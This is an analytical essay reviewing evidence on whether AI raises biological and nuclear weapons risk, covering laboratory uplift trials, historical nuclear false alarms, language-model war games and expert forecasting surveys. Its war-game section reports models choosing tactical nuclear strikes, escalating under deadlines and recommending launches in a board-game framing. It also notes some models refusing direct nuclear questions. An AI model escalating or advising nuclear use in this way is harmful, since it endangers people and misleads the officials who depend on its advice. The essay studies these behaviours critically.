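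RAND has since published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge and use inadequate benchmarks. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that one determined person can do difficult practical work, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Making an explosive also requires different skills from growing a virus. And because he managed without AI, the case complicates the argument that AI in particular increases the risk. If written instructions are enough, the internet may already provide much of the help that a chatbot would.

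### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without AI. The models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

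Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The reported 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy is an odds ratio, where odds are successes divided by failures. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the 17% that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. An analyst who multiplied a risk estimate by 4.16 would misread the statistic and also assume that test scores translate directly into successful attacks.

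The written results come from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Even so, novices with AI often did worse than a model working alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, they scored 42%, while the best model alone scored 61%. Uplift could therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

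The one exception among the eight was a long virology task on which participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. All participants in this task received the published paper that contained the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a chatbot, because participants could read the paper instead of searching for the information. If they are right, an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less from AI than one who doesn't. But this result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

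Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it scored about 35%. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could lead someone to work for months on a wrong answer.

Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that current safety techniques barely mitigate dangerous use, because the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and a good filter would have had little reason to block its questions. Another test in the study is more relevant because it covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their weapons potential, but asking for help with exam questions is still a much milder request than asking for help with an attack.

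### Beginners at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of whether AI helps novices with biology work in a physical laboratory. Earlier studies of hands-on work had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone, so the groups should otherwise have been similar.

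Participants had almost no laboratory experience, though half came from biological fields. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Five tasks represented parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

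The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting beginners' success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

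Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, with a p-value of 0.059, just short of significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks. With four independent tasks, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck is about 19%. The AI group also finished growing cells about six days sooner.

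When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because the steps follow one another, a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones, so these results amount to far fewer than 21 separate successes.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. According to the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI provides any benefit. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for each stage of a project, which would give 2.9 for three stages.

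The chat records partly explain why AI didn't help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often got the sequences and materials wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

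One result partly supports Brent and McKelvey. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Beginners can evidently pick up some tacit knowledge from videos. The beginners did much worse at assembling DNA and producing the virus.

### The size of effect the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will give a significant result if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of this size would have had 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded.

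Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks. For a significant difference, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI (17%) would have had to complete them. Twelve would have given a p-value of 0.064, which is too high, and 13 would have given 0.041. But if the true success rate with AI were 17%, fewer than 13 people would finish almost half the time. For the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result, AI would have had to more than triple the success rate, from about 7% to about 22%.

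Hong and colleagues calculated a slightly higher power, at 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% if AI tripled the odds. Even by these figures, the trial would fail to detect a doubling of the odds nearly two times out of three.

The main result is still some evidence against a large effect. The success rate without AI is uncertain, so each hypothesis can be evaluated at the rate that best fits the result. The result is then about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the success rate, and about 7 times as likely as it is if AI triples it. An analyst who began by thinking that no effect and a doubling were equally likely would modestly lower the probability of a doubling, from 50% to about 28%. The results on individual tasks are evidence in the opposite direction.

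By the standard formula, a trial with 80% power to detect a doubling from 6.6% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many. An easier first step might be to choose tasks that more beginners can finish, or to score how far each person gets, because both give more information per participant.

### Two misreadings of the laboratory trial

The trial's result of 5.2% against 6.6% doesn't prove that AI is safe, because the trial had little power to detect a difference. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions, whereas an attacker might have years to practise. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

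The trial also doesn't support the alarming conclusion that AI makes beginners 1.4 times as capable of building a virus. The interval for that estimate includes the possibility of no effect, and the tasks fell far short of making a weapon. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project. The success of five people without AI therefore doesn't show that they could have set up a laboratory or made anything dangerous.

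The trial does undermine the inference from test scores to practical ability. Both it and Zhang and colleagues' study used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. AI raised novices' VCT scores more than fivefold, but a fivefold increase is well outside the trial's interval for AI's effect on completing the core laboratory tasks. Using a VCT score to measure what a beginner could do in a laboratory therefore requires separate evidence, and the best available evidence is against using it this way.

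### Stand-ins, safeguards and old models

Researchers can't ethically ask beginners to make a dangerous virus, so Hong and colleagues used a harmless one. Their results could overstate or understate the risk. A dangerous virus might be harder to produce and would need containment and secrecy, but a real attacker might be more persistent than a student paid by the hour. The ratio of the two groups' success rates may apply to dangerous work better than the rates themselves, because both groups faced the same artificial conditions, though nobody has tested this.

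Whether safeguards are on or off also matters. A test with them off is most relevant to open models, which users can modify. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The filters might have made little difference to the trial because its tasks were harmless, but they could greatly hinder someone asking for the same help with a dangerous agent.

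Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and most of the models they tested were released in the first half of 2025. By autumn 2026, no one had published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Newer models are generally more capable, so the uplift without safeguards has more likely risen than fallen, but the old data can't show by how much.

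One large trial isn't enough to work out how many points on the VCT correspond to a given improvement in the laboratory, so researchers can't bring the trial up to date just by measuring how much newer models have improved on the test. They would need at least one more trial, with clearly better models and the same tasks.

### Results that stay private

Developers do much of the testing themselves, so they choose the tasks, decide what counts as a worrying score and control what outsiders see. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies, including some by developers, had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Meta reported running a trial with novices for one of its models but gave no results.

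Studies that find large uplift from AI may be less likely to be published, because the finding could itself be hazardous. This would be the opposite of medicine, where the missing studies are often those that found nothing. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board that considered the ethical risks of publishing before it approved publication. If AI had made the beginners five times as successful, the board might have hesitated or asked for more details to be removed. The published record could therefore be more reassuring than the full set of results. But alarming results also attract attention, and campaigning organisations have reason to publicise them, which creates pressure the other way. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

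The trial wasn't entirely independent of the companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the study design and operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so nobody could replace it unnoticed. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the sessions had ended, but before they knew who was in which group, and they disclosed the change.

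Registration would also help with missing results. If a team registers a trial and never publishes the results, outsiders can see that they are missing and ask about them, whereas they wouldn't know to ask about a test that a company ran privately and never mentioned.

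## Simulated crises and near misses in the nuclear field

Laboratory trials with beginners can't test whether AI in warning and command systems could make a nuclear-armed state more likely to launch by mistake or in a crisis. History provides very little evidence. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, against Japan in 1945, and no country has ever used them against an opponent that could retaliate with its own. Governments also classify how their command systems work, so outsiders don't know what software those systems contain.

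*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges still allow AI in decision support, where software assesses a situation or suggests options to human decision-makers. Reinhold and colleagues see possible benefits in this use, such as better intelligence and a clearer picture of events. But a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread the radar would not be breaking the pledge.

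Assessors rely on near misses and war games as substitutes for missing cases. Near misses are real events that might have led to nuclear war but didn't. War games are simulated conflicts in which players choose each side's moves.

### False alarms in Moscow and Washington

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at a secret command center near Moscow, where a computer searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that the computer was meant to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide how to react. It reported one missile, then four more. Physics Today notes that tension was already high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov suspected an error and reported a false alarm, despite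 protocol and pressure to act quickly, as NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* recounts. According to the journalist Don Sweeney, investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch.

The United States had a similar false alarm on 9 November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks, reported a Soviet missile strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents, gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), from the news agency IPS, reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recalled that he was a minute away from phoning Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned of the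 mistake.

Accounts of the phone call that woke Brzezinski differ. IPS puts the reported attack at 2,200 missiles. The blog Unredacted (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, that puts it at about 250, based on what Brzezinski told him. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, made notes at the time that raise the possibility that Brzezinski had merged two false alarms in his memory. The false alarm is well documented, but the story that Brzezinski was one minute from recommending nuclear war depends on his own recollection.

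The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false warning from the same period, about a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. On 3 June 1980, another false warning led officials to hold a conference to assess the threat. Three days later the computers produced almost the same information, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

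### What false alarms can and can't tell an assessor

These cases help explain how people and automated warnings interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 100 will be real, so an officer has good reason to doubt an alarm. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is as likely to be real as false. The four extra missiles reported in 1983 added little evidence, because a single fault in the satellite system could produce all five warnings.

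A good AI system might raise fewer false alarms, but officers would have more reason to trust it and less practice in doubting it. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the main risks of AI as an ordinary but powerful technology. If false alarms became ten times rarer but officers became twenty times as likely to act on each one, the overall risk of acting on a false alarm would double. The old cases show why both effects matter, but we can't use them to estimate the size of either.

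The near misses also cannot provide a rate of war caused by AI, since none of them involved modern AI or led to war. The five false alarms described here give only a very loose upper bound on the chance that such an alarm starts a war. If that chance were the same and independent for each alarm, it could be as high as 45% and still leave a 5% probability of no war in five alarms (1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45). The upper bound should be even higher, because the two alarms of June 1980 were nearly identical and so were hardly independent.

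Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also raises the problem of survivorship bias in the whole nuclear record. Historians can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use, so restraint may look more reliable than it is. The Federation of American Scientists urges policymakers to ask which historical reference class a claim relies on. Here that class would be early satellites and computers, whose faults may have little in common with a language model's errors.

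### Fragility or working safeguards

Petrov thought that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC thirty years later. If he was right, the system was fragile, because the world's safety depended on one man's hunch.

American officials were less worried about the 1979 alarm, and thought some of the public concern came from unfamiliarity with the technical and procedural safeguards. Their view has some support, because people caught each of these errors before anyone launched a missile. On 6 June 1980, staff dealt with the repeated warning without calling another threat conference, and the emergency command plane stayed where it was. Even in 1983, a mistaken report from Petrov would have led to a launch only if his superiors had believed it and ordered an attack.

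The dispute is mostly about what Petrov's superiors would have done. Suppose two more independent checks remained, each with a 90% chance of catching the error. A mistaken report would then have had a 1% chance of leading to a launch. If they had all trusted his report, the chance could have been far higher. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, and official judgements from the time aren't reliable. In 1984, American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war during a recent NATO exercise, but documents declassified later show that the Kremlin did fear an imminent war.

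A near miss can be evidence both that a system is dangerous and that its safeguards work, since one part failed and another caught the failure. It is better evidence of working safeguards when the planned procedure caught the error, as in June 1980, than when an officer had to go against protocol, as Petrov did. For AI, the design of the human check is therefore at least as important as the accuracy of the warning.

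### Language models as national leaders

War games let researchers create as many crises as they like. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each controlled a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, 150 in all.

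"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each simulated country's actions at −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took them 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. Nuclear actions made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions, but developers don't normally release base models like it to the public.

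A less violent model can have a higher average score. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-4 scored 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat scored 4.4, although GPT-4 used no violence and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, and the score is a sum over actions. An analyst worried about nuclear war should look at the nuclear actions separately.

Payne's study had newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, first announcing an intention and then choosing an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more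 extreme one.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a large attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out strategic war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 in open-ended games, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900 in games with a deadline, above the level of a threat of strategic attack. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. With so few games, a gap in wins at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. The games with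 deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The rules may explain much of the nuclear use. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, so concessions would usually have lost ground, and a side with enough territory won. The models also received profiles of their leaders, one of whom was described as "unpredictable" and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved differently under the same rules. This is good evidence that the models differ, but not that the rules had no effect on the overall level of violence. To show that, he would need to change the rules or have people play the same game.

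### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic concern is that they will advise the people who make them. Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested this role with multiple-choice questions that asked eight models what a real state should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the state and the wording and ran each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

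In another test of advice, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented a nuclear launch as a move in a board game. Launching guaranteed victory, the opponent couldn't retaliate, and the prompt included nothing about casualties. This study and the other two recent ones all tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
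|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Leader | Every game |
| Payne, open-ended games | Leader | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real state | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The roles, rules and wording also differed, and an analyst could not use any of these percentages to predict how GPT-5.2 would behave in a real crisis.

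Small changes to a prompt can also have a large effect. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. In another, it launched in 40% of English runs, but the figure rose to 93% when Touchent told it to reason in English. Even when an escalation prompt stayed the same, Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed only 43% of the time. The rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. They caution that this difference needn't be bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

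The lack of real stakes affects all these results. Touchent used a board game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates may therefore reflect how models play games more than what they would advise in an emergency. Human players in war games don't face real consequences either, but they have a fear of nuclear war that Payne suspects the models lack. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their results can't show whether models recommend nuclear threats more often than human advisers would.

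None of the four studies measured whether a leader would follow the AI's advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could rely on it and approve proposals with little thought, but an official might also dismiss a reckless suggestion. Researchers could test this by giving some experienced officers an AI adviser in a war game and comparing their decisions with those of officers without one. The simulations can't provide a probability of war, so until someone runs such a test, they are best used to find failures, such as restraint that disappears under a deadline.

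### AI and the spread of nuclear weapons

There is less evidence on whether AI could help a new state or a terrorist group get nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka sum up their findings on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They forecast that over the next five to ten years, AI might help a program that already has facilities and expertise, for example by improving the 3D printing of specialised parts, without putting the weapons within reach of many new actors.

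The main physical limit on building a nuclear bomb is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Producing it takes industrial facilities, and information can't replace it. If a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material, perfect technical advice on everything else can't raise its chance of building a bomb above 1 in 1,000. AI could raise that ceiling only by helping the group get the material. This limit doesn't apply to radiological weapons, which don't need fissile material. Specialists such as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller disagree widely about how likely nuclear terrorism is even without AI.

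A state can build the facilities, and AI might save it time or help it hide the work, but evidence of that would probably be secret. Jensen and colleagues also asked their models whether states such as Japan, South Korea and Iran should pursue nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. These recommendations don't show how much technical help the models could give a government that had already decided to build a bomb.

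## Asking experts and forecasters

Attack records, laboratory trials and war games all leave gaps, which assessors usually fill by asking specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from them. It can record what they believe, and why, in a form that others can criticise, but it produces no new evidence about attacks.

### How to run an elicitation

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, advise organisers to begin by writing a question that everyone will read the same way. "How likely is a major biological attack?" is too vague, because one respondent may picture five deaths and another a pandemic. A precise version might ask for the probability that someone deliberately releases a biological agent and kills at least 100 people in one country before the end of 2030. They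 also advise breaking broad questions into parts and testing the questions on a friendly expert first.

Hardly anyone is an expert on pathogens, terrorist groups and language models at once, so each respondent should answer only the questions in their own field. Organisers who invite only people they know will get a biased sample.

Each respondent then answers alone, giving a range as well as a single figure, and explains the reasoning. If they answered in a meeting, the first senior person to speak could influence everyone else's estimates. In the Delphi method, a common design, the organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, and respondents can revise their estimates over several rounds. Revising helps when someone has misread the question or missed a fact. But people can also move towards the group's answer without good reason, so the first-round answers are worth publishing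 too.

The last step is to combine the answers. Suppose three people put a yearly risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 5.7%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.2%, but the mean is 2%, ten times as high, because one person gave a much higher estimate than the others. If that person had said 57%, the mean would be 19% and the median would still be 0.2%. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three original answers multiplied together, is about 0.5%.

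An analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right figure should use the mean of the answers, while one who suspects that extreme answers are mostly mistakes has reason to prefer the median. The choice changes the expected number of deaths tenfold, so readers need to see the individual answers.

### The Lugar survey

The best-known survey of WMD risk followed few of these rules. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 people whose opinions he valued, and 85 specialists answered. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within five and ten years. The biological and chemical questions were about a major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities", and the radiological question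 was about a dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city.

| Type of attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Respondents disagreed widely about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 29%, and the four people who said 100% account for five points of that mean. Across all the attack questions, about 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, against about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Booker and colleagues suspect that many people wrote exactly 50%, and some of them may have meant "I don't know".

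Lugar also put the combined risk of some WMD attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not find a combination of the means or medians that produced these figures. But treating the four risks as independent and combining the medians gives 48% and 67%, which is close. Lugar warned that this calculation isn't valid, because the risks are related. If the same factors make all four types of attack likely, the true combined figure is lower.

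As of 2024, Booker and colleagues counted none of these attacks since the survey. The survey didn't define "major" or "numerous", so whether a chemical attack qualifies is open to interpretation. They conclude that the respondents were poor predictors, partly because so few answered at or near zero. That is too harsh for the nuclear question, because a mean of 29% implies a 71% chance of no attack, which is what happened. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues updated the 29.2% to account for the lack of attacks, and it fell only to 23.2%. The four ten-year means together are more doubtful, because they imply only a 20% chance of no attack of any type if the risks are independent.

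The survey's forecasts about new nuclear states are a better test, and the respondents did badly. The median forecast was four new states within ten years and six within twenty. At most one country has become a nuclear state since the survey, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, 60 predicted two or more new states, which was too many.

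Lugar said that the survey was not a scientific poll. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of these weapons, and he succeeded. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey by mid-2023. Of these, 105 used or mentioned the results without explicitly criticising the method, and only 14 documents mentioned how widely the answers varied. There was little sign of any effect on policy.

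### Forecasts about language models and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs), asked a much more precise question. It had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

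The respondents then estimated the same risk in 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In the scenario where a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2026, the median expert estimate rose to 1.5%. Most experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in these scenarios between 2030 and 2040. But the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

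Because of this mistake, the baseline probably included a forecast about AI progress that had proved wrong before the study came out. Someone who gave exactly the two median answers must have thought a match in early 2026 was at most 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk accounts for the whole 0.3%.

The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and they may have raised their estimates for that reason rather than because of the test itself. On learning that the test was easier to pass than they thought, they could reasonably decide that passing it means less. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, slightly below the figure for the test score. This is odd, because a practical skill in the hands of that many people should surely matter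 more than a score. The gap may just be noise, but it is a reason not to take the decimals seriously.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, almost back to the baseline, under two sets of measures. AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The lower figure reflects the experts' opinion of how well these policies would work, and nobody has tested the policies against real attackers.

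### A Delphi study of AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated 24 risks, but each estimated severity only for those in their own field. One category covered weapons and cyberattacks. The mean estimated probability that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.0% if governments and companies carried on as before, and 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

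Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the 0.3% from the biologists and biosecurity experts. Differences in what the two studies measured and reported could explain most of this gap. The category in the Delphi study combines WMD with malicious software, autonomous weapons and high explosives. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. Quoting 21% as the chance of an AI-enabled biological or chemical catastrophe would therefore be a serious mistake.

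The 95% confidence interval, from 15.1% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. It would shrink if more people of the same kind took part, even if all of them were mistaken. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise belief rather than real-world frequencies. They deliberately kept the description of the "pragmatic" efforts short, so the fall from 21% to 12% combines many people's ideas of what those efforts would be.

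### Why accuracy is hard to check

The Brier score, commonly used to grade forecasters, is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. After a year without an epidemic, a forecaster who gave a 0.3% chance of one scores 0.000009, and a forecaster who gave 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although the second forecaster put the risk five times as high as the first.

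Adding more experts helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they read the same reports, attend the same workshops and remember the same few attacks. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, their mean estimate is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 for illustration, the mean estimate of 46 experts is about as precise as that of two independent ones.

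Experts may also share an interest in overstating risks. Booker and colleagues quote Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal, who argued in 2005 that arms specialists tend to do this because a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. The forecasts of new nuclear states are consistent with his argument, though specialists may also worry more because they know more. The biologists erred in the other direction, expecting AI to take longer to pass the virology test than it did.

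The generalists in these studies, often called superforecasters, earned their reputation in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored. A good tournament record shows that a person can tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell 0.1% from 1%, or judge an event with no precedent.

One partial check is to ask the same people to predict something that will be known soon. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial with beginners. The median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would complete the core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. All three groups expected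 AI to help more than it did. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while the virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than laboratory knowledge.

The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This survey took place after o3 had passed the virology test, yet its median was a fifth of the 1.5% that the earlier panel had given for that situation. The panels and questions differed, but the result suggests that experts' estimates for a hypothetical situation are a poor guide to what experts will say once it happens.

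After learning the trial's results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may just have moved their estimates closer to the group's.

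### Similar models, opposite conclusions

Experts can agree on how to set up a problem and still disagree about the answer. Righetti gives the example of Matthew Bunn (2006) and John Mueller (2009), who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz disagreed in much the same way in 2015 about the risk of laboratory accidents.

When a model multiplies the chances of successive steps, estimates that don't sound extreme for a single step can lead to very different results for a whole plot. In an invented plot with ten steps, an 80% chance of success at each step gives the whole plot a chance of about 11%, while a 50% chance at each step gives it about 0.1%. With ten attempts in a decade, the chance of at least one success is 68% in the first case and 1% in the second.

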